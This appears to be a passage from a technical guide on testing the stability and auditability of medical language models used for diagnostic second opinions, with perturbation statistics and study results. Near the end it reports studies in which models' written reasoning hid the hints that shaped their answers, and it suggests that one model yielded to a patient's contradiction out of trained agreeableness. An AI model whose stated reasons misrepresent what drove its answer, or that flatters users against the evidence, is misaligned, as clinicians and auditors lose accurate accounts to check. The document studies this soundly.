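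Wu and colleagues classified a sex swap as a change that should not affect predictions of heart disease, and their three models violated this rule in 28% to 87% of cases. But the risk of heart disease differs between men and women, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct. The researchers had not yet applied their own clinician review or data check to the rule. When clinicians disagree about whether a change should affect the prediction, a hospital should report those results separately, along with how the clinicians were divided, rather than count them as passes or failures.

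### Telling a real change from ordinary variation

If the model ranks embolism first in 70% of runs on the same notes, two of those runs have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of disagreeing about whether it comes first. Comparing one answer before a change with one answer after it therefore reveals very little about the change's effect.

Suppose embolism comes first in 14 of 20 runs on the original notes and in 10 of 20 on the altered ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if altering the notes had no effect. Here *p* is about 0.33, so ordinary variation could easily explain the fall. If the counts were 140 and 100 out of 200, the fall would still be 20 percentage points, but *p* would be below 0.001. Detecting a true fall from 70% to 50% four times out of five takes about 100 runs of each version.

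A high *p*-value does not show that the opinion is stable. A fall from 14 to 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true change anywhere between a fall of about 50 percentage points and a rise of about 10. For an invariance test, the hospital should choose a tolerance beforehand, such as 10 points, and check that the whole 95% interval around the difference lies within it. If the model ranks embolism first in 70% of 200 runs of each version, the interval extends about 9 points either way, so the model passes. With the same rates but only 20 runs of each version, the interval extends about 28 points either way, so the model does not pass.

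Large effects take fewer runs to detect. If removing the details about the calf and the flight cuts the count from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20, *p* is about 0.001.

The software that compares diagnoses can also report false changes. In *Green Shielding* (2026), Li, Sanchez and colleagues had clinicians review pairs of diagnoses that two language models had labeled as matching or not. The clinicians usually accepted the matches, but they judged many of the mismatches to be close or partial matches. The sample that a hospital's clinicians check should therefore include apparent changes as well as matches.

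McNemar's exact test is the usual way to compare a model's answers before and after a change across many patients with known diagnoses, and *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it this way. The test counts only the patients whose answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. If the answers for 30 of 200 patients go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, *p* is about 0.008. If 21 go each way, accuracy stays the same and *p* is 1, even though 42 patients got a different answer.

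The flip rate counts only initially correct judgments that the model reverses, so answers that change from wrong to right can't offset them. If 150 of the 200 answers were right at first and 30 of those became wrong after the notes were altered, the flip rate is 20%. The hospital should also run the unaltered notes a second time. If that alone reverses 12 of the 150 (8%), only about 12 of the 20 percentage points come from the alteration.

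### Many tests, or too few

If none of the changes has an effect and the tests are independent, a hospital that runs ten invariance tests and flags any with *p* below 0.05 has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Detecting the fall from 70% to 50% then takes about 170 runs of each version instead of 100. Without the extra runs, the correction makes real instability easier to miss, which may be more dangerous than a false alarm.

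A few tests without a flip are also weak evidence that flips are rare. If the true flip rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no flips in 30 independent tests would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty tests without a flip therefore rule out only rates above roughly 10%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Ten sets of typing errors in the notes of each of three patients make 30 tests, but they provide little evidence about a fourth patient.

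### Scoring a model on both kinds of change

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, combine invariance and sensitivity tests in one framework. It works on free text, so nobody has to extract a leading diagnosis from each reply:

1. Collect the same number of answers to the original and the altered prompt.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding, and measure how similar the answers are.
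3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with those between original and altered answers.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. This gives a *p*-value without any further runs of the model.

The researchers then divide the changes into those that should alter the answer and those that should not. A change counts as detected if its *p*-value is below a chosen threshold.

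true positive rate = detected changes that should matter / all changes that should matter

false positive rate = detected changes that should not matter / all changes that should not matter

Suppose a hospital writes 8 sensitivity tests and 12 invariance tests. If one model's answers change detectably in 6 of the sensitivity tests and 3 of the invariance tests, its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold increases both rates, and the AUROC summarizes the trade-off across all thresholds.

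Rauba and colleagues tried this with advice on preventing heart disease. The advice should have stayed the same when the patient's name changed, and should have changed when a different cholesterol level or diabetes status moved the patient to another risk level. Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when the false positive rate was limited to 1%, but Mistral-7B had the highest when the limit was 5%. Both models are old, but because the best model can depend on the limit, it still makes sense to choose the limit before comparing models.

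The framework detects that an answer changed but not whether it changed in the right direction, which is a serious gap for diagnosis. If removing the swollen calf made the model more confident of embolism, that would count as a true positive. The result can also depend on the embedding model. Telling the model to act as a doctor had no significant effect when measured with one embedding model, but a highly significant effect with three others. Long prompts are also a problem, because none of eight such role instructions had a detectable effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, and many patient records are longer. For a ranked list, it is probably better to keep the two error rates but count a sensitivity test as passed only if the diagnosis moves in the direction the clinicians expected.

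### Before use and at the bedside

A hospital can test a model before use to measure how often it fails across the hospital's patients, and a clinician can test it at the bedside to see what its opinion about one patient depends on. A good result before use doesn't guarantee a good result at the bedside.

Testing a model before use takes a moderate amount of computing. Gourabathina and colleagues ran four open models three times each on 6,232 scenarios, which took about 250 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or 12 seconds per run. Suppose a hospital tested a model on 100 past patients' cases, with five altered versions of each, and ran the original and every altered version 20 times. At the same rate, those 12,000 runs would take 40 GPU-hours. If two clinicians each spent a minute on every altered case, their review would take nearly 17 hours of combined time. The hospital can reuse the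 reviewed cases when the model changes, but it has to repeat the runs.

At the bedside, the same six versions would take 120 runs. These would take 24 minutes one after another, or much less if the service handles many requests at once. Showing that the opinion is stable to within 10 points would take 200 runs of each version and about four GPU-hours, which is hard to justify for one patient. A bedside test is therefore better suited to detecting large effects. Removing the calf finding and the flight together takes only 40 runs, including 20 on the original notes. If the figure for embolism drops sharply, the clinician knows to examine the calf again and confirm the travel history. The test should not delay a scan that the woman needs anyway.

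A perturbation test at the bedside can't show whether the model's opinion is correct, because nobody knows the right diagnosis yet. The clinician should write down the expected response before running the test. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep altering the notes until the model's answer matches their own, and then to treat that answer as the real one.

### What stability adds to a confidence bound

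An opinion can pass every invariance test and still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a system that withholds answers when repeated runs disagree, with the threshold set on past questions to meet a target error rate. With one small model and biomedical questions, the error rate among the remaining answers stayed well above the strictest targets because the model repeated many of its wrong answers across runs.

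Withholding unstable opinions also changes the coverage of the remaining ones. Suppose prediction sets include the right diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital withholds the 200 least stable opinions. If 60 of the 100 misses are among those 200, coverage for the other 800 rises to 95%. But unstable cases often have long sets, which are more likely to include the right diagnosis. If only 5 of the misses are among the 200, coverage for the other 800 falls to 88%.

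Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe a drug-discovery dataset in which prediction sets were meant to miss the truth 1% of the time, but more than 30% of the sets that seemed to identify an active drug missed it. To fix this, they calibrate only on past cases that the rule used to select the new case would also have selected in its place. The selected past cases are then comparable with the selected new one, provided the cases were comparable before selection.

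Calibration is simple for a fixed rule that considers each patient separately. The hospital might withhold an opinion whenever typing errors, tone or the order of findings changes the leading diagnosis in most of 20 runs. It would then run the same tests on its 1,000 past cases, discard those that fail and set the threshold from the rest. If 800 remain, a 90% target puts the threshold at the 721st-lowest score. Each past case needs as many runs as a new one, so four versions of each case with 20 runs per version would take 80,000 runs, or about 270 GPU-hours at the earlier rate. A rule such as "withhold the 20 least stable opinions this week" is harder to calibrate, because whether one patient's opinion is kept depends on the other patients.

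The hospital also has to choose the stability rule before it calibrates. If it adjusts how much instability it tolerates until the error rate on past cases looks acceptable, the chosen limit will partly reflect chance patterns in those cases. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an existing method for choosing such a threshold exceeds its promised error rate. The hospital can avoid this problem by using one group of past cases to choose the stability rule and another to calibrate the prediction sets.

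Even then, the bound applies only to the opinions the hospital keeps. The hospital should also report how many opinions it withheld and how many of the patients in those cases turned out to have a dangerous disease.

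## What perturbation tests have found in medical models

Perturbation tests have found two opposite faults in medical models. Some models change their advice when only the wording of a case changes, and some keep a diagnosis after the finding that supported it is removed. How common these faults are in late 2026 is less certain, because several of the best-known tests used models from 2023 and 2024.

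### Wording and the patient's sex

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, on about 200 patients' messages. Some messages came with a summary of the patient's cancer care, and the rest were health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers made nine changes that should not have affected the advice. They swapped the patient's sex or removed mention of it, made the tone hesitant or colorful, or altered the typing, for example with spelling errors, extra spaces or all lower-case letters. A small Llama model then labeled whether each reply recommended self-care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a resource such as a test or referral.

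Beyond the variation between repeated runs of the unaltered message, advice about self-care changed in about 7% of cases on average, and in 13% when the patient wrote colorfully, with words such as "wow" and "really." Much of the change was toward less care. The models wrongly recommended self-care, as judged against clinicians' answers, about 4 percentage points more often for the altered messages. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed this increase.

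When messages contained extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients than for male patients. The models changed their advice about whether to see a clinician more often for women, and more often wrongly advised women against a visit. They changed their advice about self-care more often for men, but wrongly recommended self-care more often to women.

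Deleting the patient's sex may not solve the problem. The researchers removed all mention of it, asked each model to guess it, and found similar gaps between the patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women. A model can infer sex from writing style, since hesitant and colorful language is more often associated with women.

The same researchers also tested diagnosis on about 1,300 cases, most of them from licensing exams. Seven of the changes each lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points. On written vignettes, putting the text in lower case lowered accuracy as much as swapping the patient's sex (7.7 points each), which suggests that these models were sensitive to changes in general rather than to sex specifically.

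A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its individual answers change. *Green Shielding* (Li et al.) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 949 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, both in their original wording and rewritten in the first person. The rewriting changed whether the answer was right for 15% of the questions, but accuracy only fell from 59.9% to 59.6%, because almost as many answers became right as became wrong. Some of those answers would probably also have changed if the model had been given the original wording a second time.

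### Where human readers shifted too

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 US medical students. The models were GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med. They turned 200 cases into 800 versions and asked the models and students the same three questions about self-care, visits and resources. Three students judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case.

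The paper concludes that changes of sex and style affected the models more than the students. It measures stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original version reveals about the answer to the altered one. This can be high only if the answers vary from patient to patient, and the models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or other resource. A model that recommends self-care to 2% of patients and never changes an answer would score 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it to 40% and changes one answer in ten, equally often in each direction, would score 0.51 bits and appear more stable. The scores on these two questions therefore can't show that the models were less stable than the students, though they may well have been.

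Changing the format affected the students more than the models. For 100 of the cases, GPT-4 simulated a conversation between doctor and patient, then summarized it. The models' average recommendations hardly changed, but students who read the summaries recommended self-care over 30% more often than those who read the original vignettes, and tests and other resources 20% less often. They also agreed less with one another.

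The conversations and summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. If so, the students responded reasonably to a less alarming account, and the models' steadiness was a fault. Alternatively, models may be better than people at reading text written by models. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were correct, so it can't show which explanation is right. Either way, giving clinicians model-written summaries may change their opinions before they see the model's.

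### Decisive findings changed or removed

Yan and colleagues, who swapped patients' sex in the exam questions described earlier, also changed or removed patients' ages, symptoms and test results. Of the five models they tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 79% of the 4,603 original questions correctly. When the change should have led to a different answer, GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer in only 345 of 6,528 questions (5%). Random guessing would have done better, so the model was probably keeping the original diagnosis in most cases.

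More than a third of those 345 successes came from swapping the patient's sex. The swap sometimes made the question contradictory, for example by describing a boy with menstrual periods, which is easier to notice than a missing symptom. Without the changes to sex, the score was 224 of 6,146, or less than 4%.

The test was probably too strict. Expert reviewers decided that reversing a symptom changed the right answer in 2,921 of 3,463 questions. But doctors often keep a diagnosis when one typical symptom is absent, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. For some questions, the new right answer was "None of the above," an option that models tend to avoid. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why invariance tests are not enough. In tests where the right answer stayed the same, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points,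 so it would have looked excellent on those tests alone.

GPT-4.1-mini did become less accurate when evidence was missing. When Li and colleagues removed the symptoms from their exam questions, its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 38.0%. Removing test results instead lowered it to 51.3%.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested how models update as new evidence arrives. For each of 318 cases, the researchers picked a wrong diagnosis and wrote weak and strong pieces of evidence for it, matched in type and format. Strong misleading evidence raised the probability the models assigned to the wrong diagnosis and lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with weak evidence. The strong evidence still had an effect when it arrived after the model had enough information to reach the right diagnosis.

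Some of this movement is justified, because evidence for a disease should raise its probability even if the patient turns out not to have it. In another part of the test, the researchers added either a repeat of evidence already in the case or irrelevant text. Neither adds information, but the models' next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. In the case of the woman with chest pain after a long flight, mentioning her swollen calf in both the triage note and the examination could affect the model's next step through repetition alone.

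### Answer format and missing images

High exam scores can come from recognizing a familiar answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers," so a model had to reject every diagnosis listed. *CLEAR* (2026) made the same kind of change, and GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong options in only about half of the hard cases.

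Removing all the answer options also lowers accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini got 82.1% of Li and colleagues' exam questions right when it could choose from a list, and 59.9% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. On a harder exam, its accuracy was 23.2% with options and 19.3% without. Clinicians who ask for a second opinion usually don't provide a list of options, so the lower figures are more relevant.

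*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with a scan, a skin photograph or a tissue slide. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while scores on cases from the JAMA journals were fairly stable. The written descriptions probably contained enough information to answer many of these questions, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

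GPT-4o's scores fell the least when the images were removed. It may have coped well without them or made little use of them in the first place, and the test can't distinguish the two. A model used for a second opinion is a practical danger if it answers confidently when a scan has failed to upload. The system should check that the image arrived before requesting an opinion.

### Patients who contradict the findings

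*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models with 240 cases, 40 for each of six changes. The cases were new, so the models could not have memorized them. Each model answered a clean version of each case and a version with one change: irrelevant detail, everyday language, emotional language, events out of order, a different patient identity, or a patient who contradicted the findings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two senior clinicians on a sample.

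On clean cases, all seven models picked out more than 92% of the clinical facts, and five identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. They differed much more when the patient contradicted the evidence. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on the clean version but dropped it in the version with the denial.

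The flip rate, the share of initially right judgments that became wrong, was 0.273 for GPT-5 and 0.059 for DeepSeek. The table gives the counts behind these rates.

| Model | Right on the clean version (of 40) | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right on the altered version (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
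| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

These samples are small. The 95% interval for GPT-5's flip rate runs from about 13% to 46%, and DeepSeek's from about 1% to 20%. The difference between the two rates has a *p*-value of 0.039, which is weak evidence because the paper compares six models with DeepSeek.

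GPT-5 lost nine right answers but gained five, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* ≈ 0.42). Qwen3-Max had a lower flip rate but lost six right answers and gained none, so its accuracy fell further.

Shen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that GPT-5 gave way because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Models show the same tendency when they yield to a clinician's opinion. The altered cases may also have differed from the originals in more than the contradiction. In the printed example, a patient insists that their diabetes is well controlled. Both versions contain the conflict, but the altered one presents it in the patient's rambling words and ends by suggesting that the symptoms are just due to age.

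Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 14 of 28 cases after further training on medical texts, compared with 9 of 33 before. The difference could be due to chance and comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a model sold as medical will be more stable.

When emotional language made the patient sound terrified, GPT-5's score for extracting the relevant facts fell by 39%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 40%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a change in wording that is harmless for one model will be harmless for its replacement.

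### When a low flip rate misleads

The compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, had the lowest flip rate for both contradictions and everyday language. But it did badly at extracting facts when the case contained irrelevant detail, scoring 1.06 compared with 4.98 for GPT-5, or emotional language, scoring 0.41 compared with 6.14 for Gemini 3 Pro.

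Shen and colleagues conclude that the model rarely changed its judgment because it took in too little of the case to react to the change. They compare this stability to advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes in the blood can return to normal because few liver cells remain to release them.

The comparison is apt, but their evidence for it is incomplete. The extraction scores come from different cases than the flip rates. In the contradiction test itself, the compressed model was right on 37 of 40 altered cases, more than any model except DeepSeek, which would be surprising if it had taken in almost nothing. The score is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as

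score = (share of the true facts found × share of the stated facts that are true) / log₁₀(tokens in the reply + 1)

Neither share can exceed 1, so a reply of 100 tokens can't score above 0.5. The published scores must therefore include some scaling that the formula omits. A low score can also come from added material or a long reply. On clean cases, the compressed model found 93% of the facts, about as many as GPT-5, but scored only about half as high.

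Other results support the warning more firmly. GPT-4 Turbo was stable in Yan and colleagues' invariance tests, but it almost always failed to change its answer when it should have. Liao and colleagues found that counting changed answers can also miss a large change in how strongly a model favors a diagnosis. They took a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and removed a family history that named the disease. Preference for the diagnosis fell by 9.50 points on their scale for a Qwen model and by 6.13 for BioMistral, but only BioMistral's leading diagnosis changed.

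A model that diagnosed muscle strain in everyone with chest pain would have a flip rate of zero. A woman with an embolism would not count toward the flip rate, because the model was wrong about her from the start. A hospital should therefore report the flip rate together with accuracy before and after the change and the results of sensitivity tests.

### Evidence that models can cope

Some tests have found more stability. Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words, each at three levels of severity. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 conditions, although the paper's breakdown by task adds up to 161. Performance improved in 38 conditions and fell by more than half in 15.

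The changes were often severe, with typing errors affecting up to half of the characters, so this counts in the models' favor. On the task closest to clinical work, answering questions about a medical note, performance was stable or better in 47 of 54 conditions. Deleting words lowered performance the most, but part of that drop is expected, because a note with half its words missing contains less information.

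However, none of the three tasks was diagnosis. One was answering questions about notes, and the other two were classifying the emotion in tweets and the disease category of research abstracts. The score for the questions about notes measured how closely the wording of an answer overlapped with a reference, so an answer could score well and still contain a clinical error. Performance counted as "stable" even if it fell by up to 5%. One of the three models, BlueBERT, is an older type that sorts text into categories and can't write an opinion.

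Li and colleagues found a drawback to tidying up a patient's account, which might otherwise make a model's answers more stable. They collected 2,697 real questions from patients who wanted a diagnosis and had a model rewrite each one as a short, neutral case description. Five models answered both versions. Three other models had agreed on which diagnoses were plausible, highly likely or too dangerous to miss. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini alongside those for doctors' original replies to the patients.

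| Measure | Patient's own words | Neutral rewrite | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed diagnoses that were plausible | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Highly likely diagnoses included | 74% | 51% | 41% |
| Dangerous diagnoses included | 44% | 25% | 17% |
| Average number of diagnoses | 7.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Replies that stated uncertainty | 95% | 23% | 45% |

The neutral rewrite made the lists shorter and more plausible, but the lists also left out more of the dangerous diagnoses. The other four models changed in the same direction, though their coverage of dangerous diagnoses fell less, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The gentler tone may not be what shortened the lists, because the rewrite also changed the request. Every neutral version ended by asking for the most likely diagnosis, which invites a short answer.

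The longer list may be more useful for a second opinion, since the clinician already has a leading diagnosis and wants to know what they might have missed. A clinician can ask for dangerous possibilities directly. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini for them, it included more, but its average list grew from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4. Two clinicians who checked 50 of the reference lists agreed that 10 lacked at least one dangerous diagnosis.

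### What the results predict about care

None of these tests followed patients to see whether unstable answers harmed them, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether their measures predict outcomes in practice. *The Medium is the Message* comes closest, because it compares the models' advice with clinicians' answers. It found 4 extra wrong recommendations of self-care per 100 cases, which would be serious if the advice went straight to patients. But when the model gives a second opinion, a clinician has also assessed the patient and can reject the advice.

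The harm therefore depends on three rates. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients say something that conflicts with their test results, and the model abandons a correct diagnosis in 10% of those cases. The model then gives a wrong opinion for 2% of all patients for this reason. If clinicians follow half of those wrong opinions, 1% of patients get a worse diagnosis. A perturbation test measures only the 10%, so the hospital would have to measure the other two rates in its own clinics.

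Newer models have surpassed some of the older results. GPT-4 Turbo got 79% of unaltered exam questions right, a strong result in 2024. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 Japanese licensing questions right. Everyday language also seems to cause fewer problems. In the test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each kept 37 of 39 correct judgments about urgency when the patient described the problems informally. The small Qwen3-8B kept only 30 of 38. The printed example is easy, though, since the model just has to rank sudden chest pain as more urgent than a scraped knee or hair loss.

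Progress on the other faults is less clear. GPT-5.2 still had trouble rejecting a list of answers that were all wrong, and GPT-5 sometimes gave a patient's account more weight than a blood test. Both models have successors, so a hospital can use these results to decide which faults to test for, but not to estimate how often its own model will fail.

The larger errors for women also need a new test. The rates in *The Medium is the Message* come from models that few hospitals would now choose, but newer models' higher exam scores are not evidence that the gap has closed. Shen and colleagues tested newer models on pairs of cases in which the patient's identity was changed. The number of facts a model found differed noticeably between the two versions in 4 of 40 cases for DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and in 7 for GPT-5. But in their printed example, a 45-year-old male engineer with chest pain becomes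 a 68-year-old female cleaner who also complains of itchy feet and asks the doctor to look at those first. The effect of the patient's sex can't be separated in that example from the effects of age, job or way of speaking.

Forty cases are also too few to find a moderate gap in error rates. If a model were wrong for 10% of men and 17% of women, a hospital comparing separate groups would need about 370 patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same notes with only the patient's sex changed would usually take fewer cases, provided clinicians first agree that the change should not affect the answer.

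## What must be recorded for an opinion to be auditable

An auditor has to establish what the model received, what it returned and what people did with the result. The auditor may be the clinician treating the woman with chest pain after a long flight, checking the opinion a few minutes later, or a judge reviewing it several years later.

### Who audits

The treating clinician needs to check quickly whether the opinion is based on the right facts. If the text that reached the model left out the woman's swollen calf, the clinician can ignore the ranking and send the notes again.

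A hospital looks for patterns across patients, such as prediction sets that miss the right diagnosis more often after an update. It needs the same record for every case, including those that went well, because complaints alone can't show how often the model is wrong. Regulators need to know whether a product still performs as it did when its maker tested it, and what has changed since. A court has to reconstruct what the clinician knew when making the decision and be sure nobody has altered the record.

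### The record, field by field

The table fills in a record for the woman. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Why an auditor needs it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Another version, prompt or temperature could give another opinion | Dated version identifier, full prompt, temperature 0.7, no web search |
| Full input | The model can't weigh a finding it never received, and may copy a diagnosis it did | Exact text sent at 14:06, with the flight and the calf but without the clinician's diagnosis |
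| Every sampled answer | A single answer gives no sign of the variation | 20 replies: embolism first in 14, muscle strain in 3, pneumonia in 2, inflammation around the heart in 1 |
| Confidence method and calibration data | Nobody can check a bound without the cases behind it | Share of runs; 90% set containing embolism and muscle strain; threshold of 12%, set on 1,000 local cases |
| Perturbation results | They show what the opinion depended on | Calf and flight removed: embolism first in 3 of 20 runs. Findings in reverse order: 13 of 20 |
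| Clinician's view beforehand | Without it, nobody can tell whether the model changed the decision | "Muscle strain, embolism unlikely," saved at 14:02 |
| Final decision and reason | The clinician may have followed the model, overridden it or found new evidence | Opinion read at 14:11, calf examined again, scan ordered at 14:20 |

The hospital should add the scan result when it arrives, since it can't measure coverage without confirmed diagnoses.

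Saving every answer also prevents selective reporting. Muscle strain came first in 15% of the woman's runs, so a clinician who ran the model four times would have a 48% chance of seeing it ranked first at least once. If the software saved only the answer the clinician liked, the record would show that the model agreed with the clinician and omit the other answers.

The replies take up little storage space. The original notes and the two altered versions produce 60 replies per patient. At about 500 words each, these take up roughly 180 kilobytes, or less than 2 gigabytes for 10,000 patients.

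Software can make tampering detectable by computing a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each record and storing the hash where the hospital can't edit it. If anyone later changes even one character of the record, its new hash won't match the stored one. A matching hash doesn't show that the record was accurate when it was created.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

A model's written reasons may not be enough of an audit trail, because they are also generated text and may not mention what produced the answer. For example, a model could rank embolism first mainly because of the word "flight" and then write a convincing paragraph about the calf.

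Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added hints about the answer to general exam questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and the hints were artificial.

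In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's supposedly independent analyses repeated the physician's diagnoses far more often when the model had received them. An auditor who read one of these analyses would have found a plausible argument from the patient's findings and no sign of the physician's influence, which became visible only when the two groups were compared.

A model can give the same verdict on two runs but cite different evidence, as one did in Suzuki's test, so an explanation from one run may not apply to the next.

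Sometimes the hospital can't save the model's reasoning. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 through an interface that reported the length of its reasoning but not the text.

The model's reasoning is still worth keeping where it is available, whether or not it persuades doctors. If the model wrote that the woman's calves are normal, anyone can compare that with the notes and find the error. But the written reasoning is not evidence of why the model ranked embolism first. The perturbation results are better evidence of that, because removing the calf finding and the flight from the case description cut the number of runs that ranked embolism first from 14 in 20 to 3.

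### When the model changes behind its name

Commercial services often let customers request a model by an alias, a general name that can stay the same when the company replaces or adjusts the model. Nusrat and Nusrat reached Claude Opus 5.5 through an alias rather than a dated version, so they state that their results describe the model as the company served it on November 2, 2026. They couldn't control the sampling settings. The interface also added text to every session, including the date, the account's email address and guidance on handling files, so saving only the user's prompt would not have captured the full input.

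Suppose the hospital had kept only the model alias and a single reply, which put muscle strain first. A year later, a lawyer reruns the woman's notes under the same alias, and embolism comes first in 19 of 20 runs. Nobody could tell whether the model had improved since then or whether the original model would also have usually put embolism first and the saved reply was an exception.

A dated model version solves part of the problem until the company withdraws it. Even while it is available, answers from shared servers can vary, so an auditor should expect a similar spread of answers rather than identical text. Exact reproduction would require an open model on a dedicated machine, set up as in Suzuki's test.

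A hospital that depends on a commercial service can watch for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of past cases every week. Thirty cases with 20 runs each would take about two GPU-hours at the rate used earlier. If the average share of runs that rank the right diagnosis first fell from 70% to 60%, the hospital would detect the drop more than nine times out of ten. It should also compare results case by case, because an update that improves some diagnoses and worsens others may leave the average unchanged.

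### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

A complete record is of little use if the auditor misses what is wrong. One way to test an auditor is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with prediction models, conventional statistical programs that turn a fixed list of measurements into a risk estimate.

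They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. From each they made three flawed copies:

- One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup defined by two or three characteristics, such as age and high blood pressure. The change would turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%.
- In another, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk of death.
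- The third had an implausible jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

The auditor, a language model called GPT-6 Astra, could submit invented patients and read the predictions, but it could not see inside the models and did not know which had a planted flaw. It audited each of the 32 models three times. Of these models, 24 were flawed, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of their 72 audits (96%). All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 flawed models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

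Liu and Yang also wrote a script that queried the audited models without using a language model. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed a check against the audited model. The comparison favors the script, because Liu and Yang knew which flaws they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of problem. No one yet knows how well it would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

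False alarms were the main weakness. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems per audit for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most failures described real features that were too small or too local to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, so a reported problem is weak evidence that a model has a serious flaw.

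Nusrat and Nusrat found a similar result with small networks that screen radiotherapy planning requests. Claude Opus 5.5 read the numbers inside each network and named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed ones, but it cleared only two of five healthy ones without the researchers pressing it for a final answer. Running the networks on test requests and comparing their decisions with the written protocol detected every flaw.

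If people can write down the right behavior, a simple program may be a better auditor than a language model. But nobody can write a complete protocol for diagnosis from free text, so a language model's breadth could help there.

Neither study audited a language model that gives second opinions. That would be harder, because the input can be any text and the answer varies from run to run. A hospital could still use the method by preparing copies of its system in which software drops the last line of every note, tells the model to play down embolism in women, or switches to an older version. It would mix these with unaltered copies and ask its auditors to find the faults. Ten planted flaws would be a modest test, since an auditor who detects only 74% of such flaws would still find all ten about 5% of the time.

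### The rules in the United States

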